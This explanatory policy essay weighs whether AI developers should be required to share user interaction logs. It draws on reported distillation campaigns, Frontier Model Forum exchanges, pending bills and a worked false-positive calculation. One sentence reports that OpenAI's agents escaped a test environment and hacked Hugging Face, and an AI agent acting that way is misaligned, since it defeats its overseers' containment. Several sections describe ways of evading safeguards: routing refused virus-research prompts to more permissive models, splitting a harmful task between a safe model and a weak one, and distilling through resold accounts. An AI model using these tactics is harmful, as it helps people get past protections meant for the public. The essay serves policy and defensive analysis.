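# Should AI developers be required to share user interaction logs with each other?

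## What interaction logs contain and what a duty to share them could mean

Interaction logs are records of what people type into AI models and what the models produce in reply. Companies that run these models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Anthropic with Claude, store these logs. Each company searches its own logs for people who use its models for fraud, hacking or more serious abuse, and closes their accounts. It does not normally see its competitors' logs, so someone banned by one company can continue with another. A sharing duty is meant to address this by legally requiring AI developers to give each other interaction logs or information drawn from them.

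As of December 2026, no country appears to require AI developers to share user interaction logs with each other. The closest AI laws require developers to report to governments. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 each require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, and that a report needs little more than a date and a brief summary. The European Union's AI Act also requires incident reports to regulators, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says this duty has key limitations. Compulsory sharing of user records between competitors does exist in web search, where orders require Google to give search data to rivals.

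Bills on this subject introduced in Congress in 2026 also mostly require developers to report to the government. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours, as the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would permit developers to exchange security information with each other but not require it. Senators also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense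 bill*.

### The parts of a log

*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, separates conversations from their metadata. The conversation is the text, images and other media that pass between user and system. The metadata covers times, session numbers, model version, errors, refusals, policy violations, whether the user asked for a second answer, and the user's identity, device and location. Logs from AI agents, which act through other software, also contain tool calls, which are records of the commands that the model sent to a browser, a mail program or a database.

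The log in this table is invented. A user asks an AI agent to chase unpaid bills.

| Part of the log | Entry | What a reader could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and session | 14 October 2026, 09:12, session 7f3a | Whether requests come at a human or a machine's pace |
| Account | User 48213, paid plan, work email address, payment card | Who the user is, or pretends to be |
| Device and network | Laptop browser, internet address in Leeds | Links to other accounts on the same machine or network |
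| Prompt | Request for a firm email about an overdue invoice, with a payment link | The stated purpose |
| File | Spreadsheet with the names, addresses and debts of 340 customers | Personal details of people who never used the system |
| Output | The finished email | Whether the model helped, and how well it writes |
| Tool call | Mail program, 340 messages sent | What happened outside the conversation |
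| Safety record | Model version, phishing score of 0.62, no refusal | How the developer's safeguards judged the request |
| User's reaction | Two requests for a new version | Whether the user was satisfied |

The user could be a small firm collecting its debts or a criminal phishing for card numbers. Nicholas uses a similar email to show how little a conversation reveals about its context. Telling the two apart would mostly require knowing where the payment link leads, and perhaps whether the same link has appeared in another company's logs. Sharing logs is attractive because it would make that second check possible. But the log also exposes 340 people who had no say in this, and removing the user's name would not protect them.

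A duty to share only users' exchanges would leave out some important records. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena describe the test as an internal evaluation that partly used an unreleased model. No customer was involved, so the duty would not cover the test's logs.

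### Who holds the log, and for how long

OpenAI holds the logs from ChatGPT because it builds the model, runs it and provides the application. Often, separate businesses do these jobs. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the model's developer from the host, whose servers run the model, and from the application developer, whose product people use. For example, the language-learning product Duolingo Max ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the French developer Mistral had its Mistral Large model hosted on Microsoft's cloud. In such arrangements, the application developer receives the usage data, and the model's developer may hold none of it. The host also receives and processes the data, although its customers often expect it not to look.

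The reach of a statute would therefore depend heavily on how it defines "developer". Read literally, the word would exclude Microsoft's records of interactions with Mistral's model. When OpenAI's model runs inside another company's product, OpenAI may know that company well but know almost nothing about the person typing. Models with openly available weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, are even harder to cover because anyone with suitable hardware can run one privately. The only log, if there is one, is then held by the person whose behaviour is in question.

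Developers keep logs to show users their past chats, train later models, bill customers and investigate abuse. Retention periods change often. In 2025, Anthropic kept consumer chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and for about 30 days if not. It could keep conversations that its systems flagged as violating its usage policy for up to two years. OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations until the user deleted them, then generally erased them within 30 days. It kept data from its API, which lets other software connect directly to its models, for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Both companies also offered some business customers "zero data retention" contracts, under which they did not store prompts and outputs after responding, with narrow exceptions.

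Any duty to share logs would have the same gaps. If a criminal campaign takes two months to come to light, ordinary API logs from its first weeks may already have been deleted. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer has no logs to share. A legislature could order developers to store more, but that would override business contracts and create larger stores of private conversations, which makes little sense as a safety measure unless the gain is large. If the law doesn't require more storage, a developer that dislikes sharing can keep less. Arnold and Llerena see the same incentive in incident reporting, where a company that must report only what its risk assessments find has a reason to skip them unless the law also sets minimum requirements for those assessments.

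### What could change hands

"Sharing logs" can mean different things, and much disagreement about it probably comes from people picturing different material. The most revealing version is the raw log, with everything in the table. Besides the privacy problem, sharing raw logs would give competitors the model's outputs in bulk, which they could use for distillation, meaning training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes campaigns that use hundreds of burner and resold accounts and thousands, sometimes millions, of prompts to extract American models' capabilities. Nicholas had warned in 2024 that competitors who obtained usage data could recreate a product far more cheaply. A duty to share raw logs would give them this material without the need for fake accounts. If the logs also contained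 the model's intermediate reasoning, which developers often hide from users, the recipients would get better material than many distillers manage to extract.

Pseudonymised logs have codes in place of names, but someone with extra information can still trace them to a person. A random string replaces the user ID, and the email address and card number are removed, but a spreadsheet of debtors in the conversation remains unless somebody finds and cleans it. Free text is full of such details. Pseudonymisation also doesn't reduce the value of the outputs to a rival.

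A narrower option is to share only conversations that a developer's automated or human review has flagged as possible misuse. Most users' conversations would then not be shared. But which conversations are shared would depend on where each developer sets its threshold. The invented log, with a phishing score of 0.62, might be flagged at one company and not at another. A flag is also only a suspicion, so if the user in Leeds really was collecting debts, sharing the log would give an innocent firm's customer list to the developer's competitors.

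Indicators are small items that help others recognise a threat, such as an account detail, a file fingerprint, a prompt pattern or the payment link in the example. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes a list of indicators for use against distillation from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank: "account indicators, network origins, behavioral patterns, and hashed prompts". A hashed prompt is a short code computed from the text. Two companies can compare codes to discover that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. With an ordinary hash, changing a single letter breaks the match, so the method catches copied prompts better than reworded ones.

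Developers can also share what they have learned without sharing the records. Such a finding might be a written account of how a group disguises phishing as debt collection, or a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Many jailbreaks come from red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, which involves no customer conversations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which leading developers exchange threat information under a voluntary agreement, mostly shares findings of this kind. Its categories are vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons. *Coordinated Disclosure* (2024) similarly proposes that developers, US agencies and other companies tell each other about dangerous capabilities, roughly as security researchers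 already do with software flaws. A finding can also take the form of a trained detector, a small model that recognises a type of misuse, which the recipient can run on its own traffic without seeing the conversations used to build it.

Statistics are the least revealing form of sharing. A figure such as "forty accounts sent debt-themed phishing in October" helps a ministry set priorities but doesn't help anyone catch another such account. Nicholas adds that the methods behind companies' published figures can be unclear, and that the figures can end up serving the company's interests.

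### Recipients and purposes

The same log carries different risks depending on who gets it. A rival can immediately close the matching account, but it also has the most to gain from the outputs. A clearing house, which receives information from competitors, processes it and passes on only what each needs, removes much of the temptation to exploit those outputs, but it is one more organisation that can leak. In August 2026 Channel Dive reported a proposal along these lines from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations. Its Shared AI Findings Exchange would collect findings about security incidents involving AI agents, tell the affected organisations and publish lessons. Members would be expected to meet deadlines.

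A regulator can compel disclosure and investigate, but it cannot close accounts, so it must pass on what it learns before that information can protect anyone. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict this, and they want governments to have the power to warn vulnerable companies. This would be an indirect form of compulsory sharing between developers, because each would report to the state and the state would tell the others. Finally, researchers want to know how people use AI in general. Nicholas proposes that users donate their chats and that companies publish statistics and try out protected forms of direct access.

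The purpose of sharing matters as much as the recipient, because it determines how much data is enough. Blocking a phishing gang takes a web address and a few account details. A study of how teenagers use chatbots needs a broad sample but no identities. Helping smaller companies compete, which is the aim of the Google orders, would take very large numbers of ordinary conversations, which a safety rule should leave alone. A statute that names safety as its purpose but demands bulk logs has probably confused these purposes.

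### Who argues for what

Nobody prominent appears to propose that AI developers give each other their full logs. Existing calls for mandatory sharing concern reports to governments, so the case for a duty between developers has to draw on arguments about related questions.

One argument for a duty to share logs is that no single company holds all the evidence. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that the information needed to counter distillation "is distributed amongst a wide array of industry actors", as Just Security reports. Voluntary exchange through the Forum leaves gaps, because it has no startup members and SpaceXAI has not joined. Writing about reporting to governments, Stein and colleagues observe that voluntary schemes depend on goodwill and may favour the companies most willing to talk, while mandatory schemes apply to every company. Arnold and Llerena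 expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Barton-Cooper argues in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the non-disclosure agreements in developers' reporting programmes can indefinitely stop outside researchers from telling other developers about a jailbreak.

Objections to a duty to share logs concern the people whose conversations they contain and the value of the outputs. State legislators are moving to restrict the circulation of chat data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) lists measures from data minimisation (collecting no more than necessary) to bans on selling chat logs. Stein and colleagues note that collected information about misuse can also instruct criminals. Competition concerns apply less clearly. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,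 call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Both criticisms concern a coordinated slowdown of AI development, and it would be a stretch to apply them to exchanging the addresses of phishing sites.

The middle position, narrow sharing with legal protection, has nearly all the named supporters. Besides Schiff and Banks, they include Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, who introduced the bill in the House. Just Security reports that RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute have asked the antitrust agencies for guidance on such collaboration, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants clearer frameworks and protections. These supporters agree that company lawyers, afraid of antitrust suits,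 stop engineers from talking. Meserole's testimony supports this: members had discussed how to identify distillation only cautiously, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". Just Security's article is advocacy, since its authors work through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, but it concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also hold companies back. The disagreement with supporters of a duty is over which obstacle matters more. Permission should be enough if companies mainly fear lawsuits, but if rivalry is the main obstacle, they will keep withholding information after the law changes unless they are required to share it.

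The Senate bill is also narrower than the phrase "AI security" suggests. It protects exchanges made in good faith and exclusively for security purposes. Recipients must have internal controls against other uses, and a company that claims the protection must prove that it qualifies. The covered risks include weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Ordinary fraud isn't listed, so the phishing email from Leeds probably wouldn't be covered. For covered risks, the bill doesn't limit how revealing the shared material may be. Its definition of "assistance" expressly includes data, which could mean whole conversations. The bill lifts only antitrust liability, so privacy law and customer contracts still apply.

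## Misuse that a single developer cannot see

The safety case for requiring developers to share logs depends on the assumption that some misuse looks harmless to every developer that handles part of it. Suppose someone asks developer A's model for help sabotaging a town's water pumps, and A closes the account. The saboteur then opens accounts with developers B and C. B's model writes a program that reads messages from the type of controller the pumps use, which is a normal thing for an engineer to want. C's model drafts a friendly email to the water company's maintenance staff. A has the only conversation that reveals the plan but doesn't know where the saboteur went next, while B and C each see only an ordinary request.

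Evidence on whether this happens comes mostly from the threat reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about accounts they have closed. The companies choose which cases to include, and Anthropic describes those in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) as the most notable rather than typical. Such reports can show that people move between developers, but not how often. An operation spread too thinly for any developer to notice would not appear in them.

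### People who moved between developers

In one small case, OpenAI noticed a banned actor returning to its platform and told Anthropic. Anthropic searched its own accounts and found someone producing Kenyan political posts in batches of 50, written to pass for spontaneous public opinion. Some praised the energy minister for stopping an electricity price rise, and others described the opposition as falling apart before the 2027 election. The same person used the same method to advertise shops. The tip probably mattered, because a legitimate marketing agency might make similar requests. The harm was slight, though, since Anthropic judged the campaign never reached a real audience.

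Developers can also link misuse across their services through published reports. In 2024 OpenAI shut down an influence operation it called "A2Z" (an influence operation is a campaign that disguises who is behind a political message). The next year Anthropic described an operation it had removed from Claude. OpenAI connected it to the actor behind A2Z and credited Anthropic's detailed public account for the connection (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). Neither company had to share logs, but the link came only after both had shut the operations down.

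Sometimes a developer cannot tell which other company's model an operation used. A Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed in 2024 came back in 2025 with propaganda aimed at Africa and Britain. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), the operators had ChatGPT write video scripts, cut them into two-sentence pieces and turned each piece into a prompt for another company's video model. OpenAI could see the prompts and find the finished videos on TikTok, but could not tell which company's model had made them. That company presumably saw only requests for short clips. Its records would have shown that its model made the videos, though knowing this may not have achieved much, since the operation's main X account had 172 followers.

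In the most serious case, in May 2026, Anthropic's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in regions where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's software sent a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse. The competitor would have had no sign that another developer's model had refused them.

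Anthropic banned the accounts and told the affected developers and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The operator also changed the software to send biology prompts to more permissive models from the start. Some users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-data-retention contracts, which leave no logs to share. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, and such research can also help make vaccines, but the case comes close to the invented one. It is also a reason not to expect too much from sharing, because the project continued after Anthropic warned the other developers.

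### Several models for one job

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes more generally that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. They may do this because one model is cheaper or better at a given job, rather than to hide anything.

In 2026, Anthropic banned a Chinese app studio that had used models from more than one developer to run a dating fraud. Its more than 20 apps promised human company, but Claude played about three in four of the profiles. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 of these fake profiles sent roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. A smaller model from another provider suggested replies for the real people the studio hired to make video calls, and an image model produced profile pictures. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic found that no single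 exchange revealed the deception or the way users were charged. The image model's provider would have seen even less. Anthropic told the other providers what it had found. Still, Anthropic's own logs recorded most of the fraud, so the case is weaker evidence for pooling logs than the number of companies involved suggests.

OpenAI's 2025 report describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and improve malware. Security companies were already tracking the same activity, and the email address used for at least one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The group asked ChatGPT how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI couldn't confirm whether the group did so. A US requirement to share logs might not have helped, because it would be hard to enforce against DeepSeek.

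A shared email address is much stronger evidence of a link than similar content. In another investigation, OpenAI found that an account in one Chinese influence campaign had posted images that accounts in an earlier campaign had also used, but it did not consider this enough to prove a connection.

### Splitting a task so that each part looks harmless

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed before most of these cases that models which are safe on their own can be misused in combination. In the paper, an attacker gives the difficult but innocent part of a task to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful part to a weak model that rarely refuses. The strong model never does anything its developer forbids, so the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak.

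In one of their experiments, an attacker sought working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, wrote secure code, and Llama 2 70B, a model with openly available weights, added the flaw. Together they succeeded in 43% of 300 tasks. Neither got much above 3% alone, even when the attacker divided the task into steps and gave all of them to the same model. Some pairs gained far less. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded in 25% of tasks alone and 31% with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 judged the results and the tasks were machine-written, so the exact rates are not very reliable, but judging errors could not easily explain a jump from 3% to 43%. The models are also long out of date.

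An attacker can run a weak model like Llama privately, which limits what a duty to share logs can reveal. The developer of the strong model is then the only company with a log, and that log contains sound code. Anthropic's September report describes a case with the same gap. A researcher in China used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences, and also ran a model on an internal network and connected it to the software. No other developer had that model's logs, so a sharing duty would have given Anthropic no new information.

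Misuse split between two models would be easier to catch by sharing logs if companies host both models, and Anthropic reports one such case. To improve its own model's hacking skills, Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, had another American developer's best model solve hacking exercises and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Zhipu had first tried Claude Fable, a stronger model, but its safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees picked the other two models because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The other American developer could see only the exercises being solved, while Anthropic mainly saw the grading. Anthropic still worked out what Zhipu was doing, perhaps because grading meant showing Claude the other model's answers.

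### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Zhipu was collecting this material to train its own models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic disclosed two rounds of such campaigns in 2026. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese developers. Its September report named seven developers, including the same three.

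| Company | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Not given separately | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | February | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Not given separately | Coding and tool use |
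| Alibaba | September | Over 151 million, May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak | Written-out reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | September | Over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | Written-out reasoning |
| DeepSeek | September | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Not given | Written-out reasoning |
| Zhipu | September | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | 273 in one ten-day operation | Written-out reasoning, hacking skills |
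| Xiaomi | September | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Over 1,500 | New training data from its own users' coding sessions |

Anthropic gave no totals for the other two. SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors. MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect its customers' prompts and the models' responses.

Distillation can be misuse that looks harmless in pieces. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such prompt is unobjectionable, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. All those accounts were Anthropic's own customers, so it could see the pattern without anybody else's logs. It used network addresses, payment and timing patterns, and request metadata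 to establish who was behind a campaign. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors, so outside information seems to have helped mainly to identify who was responsible.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on the same campaigns, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. As CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports, the agencies said that these companies had drawn on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024. Moonshot alone had allegedly used 18 American models. The companies spread their requests over different accounts, models and platforms, so any one developer saw only part of the total.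 The agencies recommended "effective information-sharing" between government, industry and allied countries, but the recommendation is not binding.

Both the advisory and Anthropic's reports suggest that details about accounts and resellers are the most useful things to share. Distillers often buy access from the same resellers. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts serving Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool, and some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A list of a reseller's payment cards and network addresses could therefore help several developers against several distillers. It would help less where the reseller hides its customers well. The advisory describes "third-party aggregators that automatically obfuscate user metadata to avoid detection" (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

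Sharing the conversations themselves would be much harder to justify. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with those of unrelated customers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi also passed their own users' conversations to Claude, apparently without telling them. The conversations included names, email addresses, company data and, in some cases, working passwords for other systems. If Anthropic had to give its rivals full logs of the campaigns, it would further spread the private data of people the distillers had already exposed.

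It is also debatable how much distillation is a safety problem. Anthropic argues that distilled models can acquire dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards, even when the copied exchanges contain little about dangerous subjects. That is plausible, but Anthropic is also defending its product against competitors. A safety rule justified mainly by distillation would serve both safety and Anthropic's commercial interests, and it would be hard to tell how much it served each.

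### What a second flag is worth

A hypothetical example shows what cross-checking between developers could add. Suppose developer A has 100 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Because there are about a million innocent accounts for every malicious one, the detector produces 90 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. Reviewers would have to open roughly 1,100 flagged accounts to find one offender.

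Now suppose that 10 million of the innocent users and 50 of the malicious ones also use developer B, whose detector is equally good. The companies decide to act only on people whom both have flagged. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by A makes a mistake by B no more likely, the results are:

- correct double flags: 50 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 40;
- false double flags: 10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001, or 10.

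Four out of five double flags would be right if the detectors' errors were independent, but that is a generous assumption. A virologist asks about viruses wherever she has an account, and a security tester asks about break-ins, so a person who falsely triggers one detector is more likely to trigger another. If an innocent user flagged by A has a 10% chance of a flag from B, the false double flags rise to 10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 1,000. There are then about 25 innocent people for every offender. That is still far better than 1,100, but closing accounts on that basis without human review would be reckless.

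The last two rows of the table show what happens if A works alone and adds a second, equally accurate check.

| Method | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, one check | 90 | About 100,000 | 0.09% |
| A and B, independent errors | About 40 | 10 | 80% |
| A and B, 10% chance of a repeated error | About 40 | About 1,000 | 4% |
| A alone, two independent checks | 81 | About 100 | 45% |
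| A alone, two checks, 10% chance of a repeated error | 81 | About 10,000 | 0.8% |

Involving B helps by showing when an account at A and an account at B belong to the same person. To establish this, the companies need to compare identifiers such as email addresses, payment cards or device details. They don't need each other's conversations, because each has already judged its own. They can compare the identifiers through private matching, a cryptographic method that reveals only the overlaps. Someone may want to read the conversations behind a match before acting, but in this example that would affect between 50 and about 1,040 people rather than 100 million.

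Linking accounts also has weaknesses. Requiring two flags reduces the number of offenders caught from 90 to 40, mostly because half of them never used B. A double flag therefore works better as a reason to review an account sooner than as a requirement for acting. Offenders can also avoid a match by using new details, as the operator of the biology platform did. If half the matches fail, the number caught falls from 40 to 20. Worse, the details may belong to someone else. Anthropic describes a hacker who attacked European political groups for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. To the developer, such activity appears to come from the key's rightful owner, so a match could put the victim under suspicion at a second company.

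The calculation also assumes that both detectors catch 90% of offenders, which is wrong for the saboteur because B and C received ordinary requests. If each has a 10% chance of flagging a person who splits a project this way, both will flag 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of such people, which is an average of 0.5 out of 50. Requiring two flags therefore works worst on misuse split across developers, the kind that is supposed to justify sharing.

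Sharing A's ban with B and C would help against the saboteur. A has read the conversation about the pumps and knows what the person wants. If it sends B and C the account's identifiers and a brief reason for the ban, they can look again at a controller program and an email that would otherwise not seem suspicious. But A must finish its own review first, because if it passed on every automated flag, the flags would cover about 10,000 innocent customers of B along with 45 offenders.

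### What better detection inside each company could do

The table also supports an objection to sharing logs. With two independent checks of its own, A catches 81 offenders, twice as many as it catches with B's help, because it also covers those who never used B. The second check might look at payments and several weeks of account behaviour. Two checks in one company probably repeat each other's mistakes more often than checks in different companies do, because they draw on the same records. Even so, a developer can improve its own checks without sending anybody's data to a rival.

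Developers already work partly like this. OpenAI's 2025 report says that its investigators look at patterns of behaviour, because requests for translation or code often look innocent on their own. Anthropic's September report covers nine influence operations. The company found seven through its own investigations, one through a tip from a research group that tracks Russian mercenaries, and the Kenyan one through a tip from OpenAI. Anthropic also found, without outside help, a group in Yemen that was designing guided weapons and had split the work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose.

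Each company could also detect more misuse in its own logs. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer. Its safeguards did less well when the same person broke the work into small tasks and spread them over later sessions. Anthropic's own logs contained everything needed to connect those tasks. A developer that struggles to connect its own customers' requests would probably gain little from another company's conversations, and tools for finding patterns in bulk, such as Anthropic's Clio, may be a better use of its resources.

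The seven cases out of nine are not a fair test, however, because a company's report includes only what that company was able to find. A company's own monitoring also can't reveal facts the company never had. B could read everything the saboteur typed and still see only an engineer who wanted a program for a pump controller. This supports requiring A to tell B about a confirmed ban, but gives little support for requiring either company to hand over its logs.

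## How AI developers exchange threat information now

AI developers sometimes warn each other about people they have banned. OpenAI told Anthropic about the person behind the Kenyan political posts, though no law required it to. Requiring developers to share logs would therefore help only where voluntary warnings are missing, late or too vague to act on.

The most organised exchange runs through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of the most capable models. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. In the meantime, when Anthropic published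 several jailbreaks and OpenAI published threat reports, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

### What the agreement covers

Members can share three kinds of information. "Vulnerabilities" are weaknesses in the models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. "Threats" are attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them. For these, members can share suspected culprits, methods of attack and technical indicators. "Capabilities of concern" are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement is meant for serious dangers to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced hacking.

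These categories leave out much of the misuse that developers report. The definition of a threat covers attacks on AI models, but a fraudster who pays for an account and asks for persuasive messages isn't attacking the model. The table shows how the published wording applies to some real cases and to the invented water-pump saboteur.

| Information a developer might share | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
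| A new jailbreak that gets a model to help with a toxin | Yes | It is a vulnerability |
| Accounts that a reseller uses for distillation | Probably | Fraudulent accounts are a form of unauthorised access |
| The platform that sent virus research to a competitor's model after Claude refused it | Probably | It evaded Anthropic's regional limits, and the danger is biological |
| Developer A's ban on the saboteur | Unclear | The account was ordinary, but the plan might count as an advanced cyber threat |
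| The Chinese app studio's fake dating profiles | Probably not | It is consumer fraud |
| The Kenyan political posts | Probably not | They involved neither an attack on a model nor a large-scale danger |

The saboteur's case is the most important to settle, because a confirmed ban is probably the most useful thing A could pass on. The members could settle it themselves by changing the wording.

The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, including detecting misuse, testing models, preparing for incidents and safety research. Another is creating synthetic training data to fix known safety gaps, so shared material can play a small part in training a competitor's model. The brief doesn't explain how anyone checks that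 recipients keep to the permitted uses. That may be acceptable for a collection of jailbreaks, but it would be a serious weakness if members exchanged full logs.

The Forum says it has set up legal and technical arrangements that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It gives few details of how they work.

### What the Forum has disclosed about the results

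In February 2026, nearly a year after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. Other companies can test the jailbreaks in such a repository on their own models.

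Members also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, which could serve a good or a bad purpose. For example, a question about how a virus infects cells might come from a student or from someone planning an attack, and companies can compare how their models should answer it. The Frontier Model Forum has since produced a common method for rating the severity of jailbreaks that bypass a model's cyber safeguards. Companies previously had no agreed method, which presumably made it harder to decide which shared jailbreaks to fix first.

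Members could achieve these useful results without exchanging anything about particular customers. It is much less clear how well the exchange helps trace people who move between developers. The May brief says that shared information "has led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but doesn't name any. Neither document says how many warnings members have sent, how quickly recipients acted on them, or how often members declined to share something.

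The Forum also doesn't say whether members ever share users' conversations. They might share excerpts. If a customer invents a jailbreak and the developer adds it to a shared repository, the developer has shared part of that customer's log, even if it removed the customer's name. Anyone drafting a sharing law would need to know whether this happens, because requiring members to share what they already share would change little.

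### The argument that sharing depends on trust

The Forum argues in the May brief that companies will withhold information if they expect a disclosure to lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or an advantage for a competitor. It therefore wants to separate three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in which everyone gives and receives information. Incident reporting is a one-way notice to an authority after something has gone wrong, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage.

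The Forum advises designing exchanges so that taking part doesn't trigger reporting requirements. Suppose Meta discovered a jailbreak that made its model give detailed help with a toxin, and telling OpenAI's engineers obliged Meta to file a report with a regulator. Meta's lawyers would probably want to approve every such message, so OpenAI would learn of the jailbreak later, or not at all. The advice is sensible, but a legislature could also follow it in a law that made sharing compulsory.

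Separating the activities also allows each to have its own deadline. A warning that a banned saboteur may have opened an account elsewhere is most useful within hours, even if A doesn't yet know how much the saboteur achieved. A regulator that wants to know why A's safeguards failed has to wait for an investigation. The Forum warns that deadlines which ignore this difference produce premature and unreliable reports. It also warns that vague mandates can lead to too much sharing, which leaves recipients without the context they need to judge the information. For example, if A passed on every automated flag, B would hear about 10,000 innocent customers.

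The appeal to trust is weaker as an argument against requiring companies to share. The brief covers only voluntary sharing and doesn't address what would happen if a law required it. Such a law would bind the Forum's members, so they have an interest in keeping the exchange voluntary. And if fear makes companies withhold warnings, that could be a reason to require those warnings.

Still, the Forum is right that a law can't compel everything that makes a warning useful. An engineer at A might mention that one email address is a reliable lead but that the network address belongs to a university with thousands of users. A company that shares only because it must could comply without adding such details. So whether a duty to share would do more good than harm depends partly on how much of this informal help members give each other now, and the Forum hasn't disclosed that.

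### The exchange about distillation

The best-known use of the Frontier Model Forum concerns distillation. The Forum published *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) on 23 February, the same month Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distillation. In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to share information that would help them detect such campaigns.

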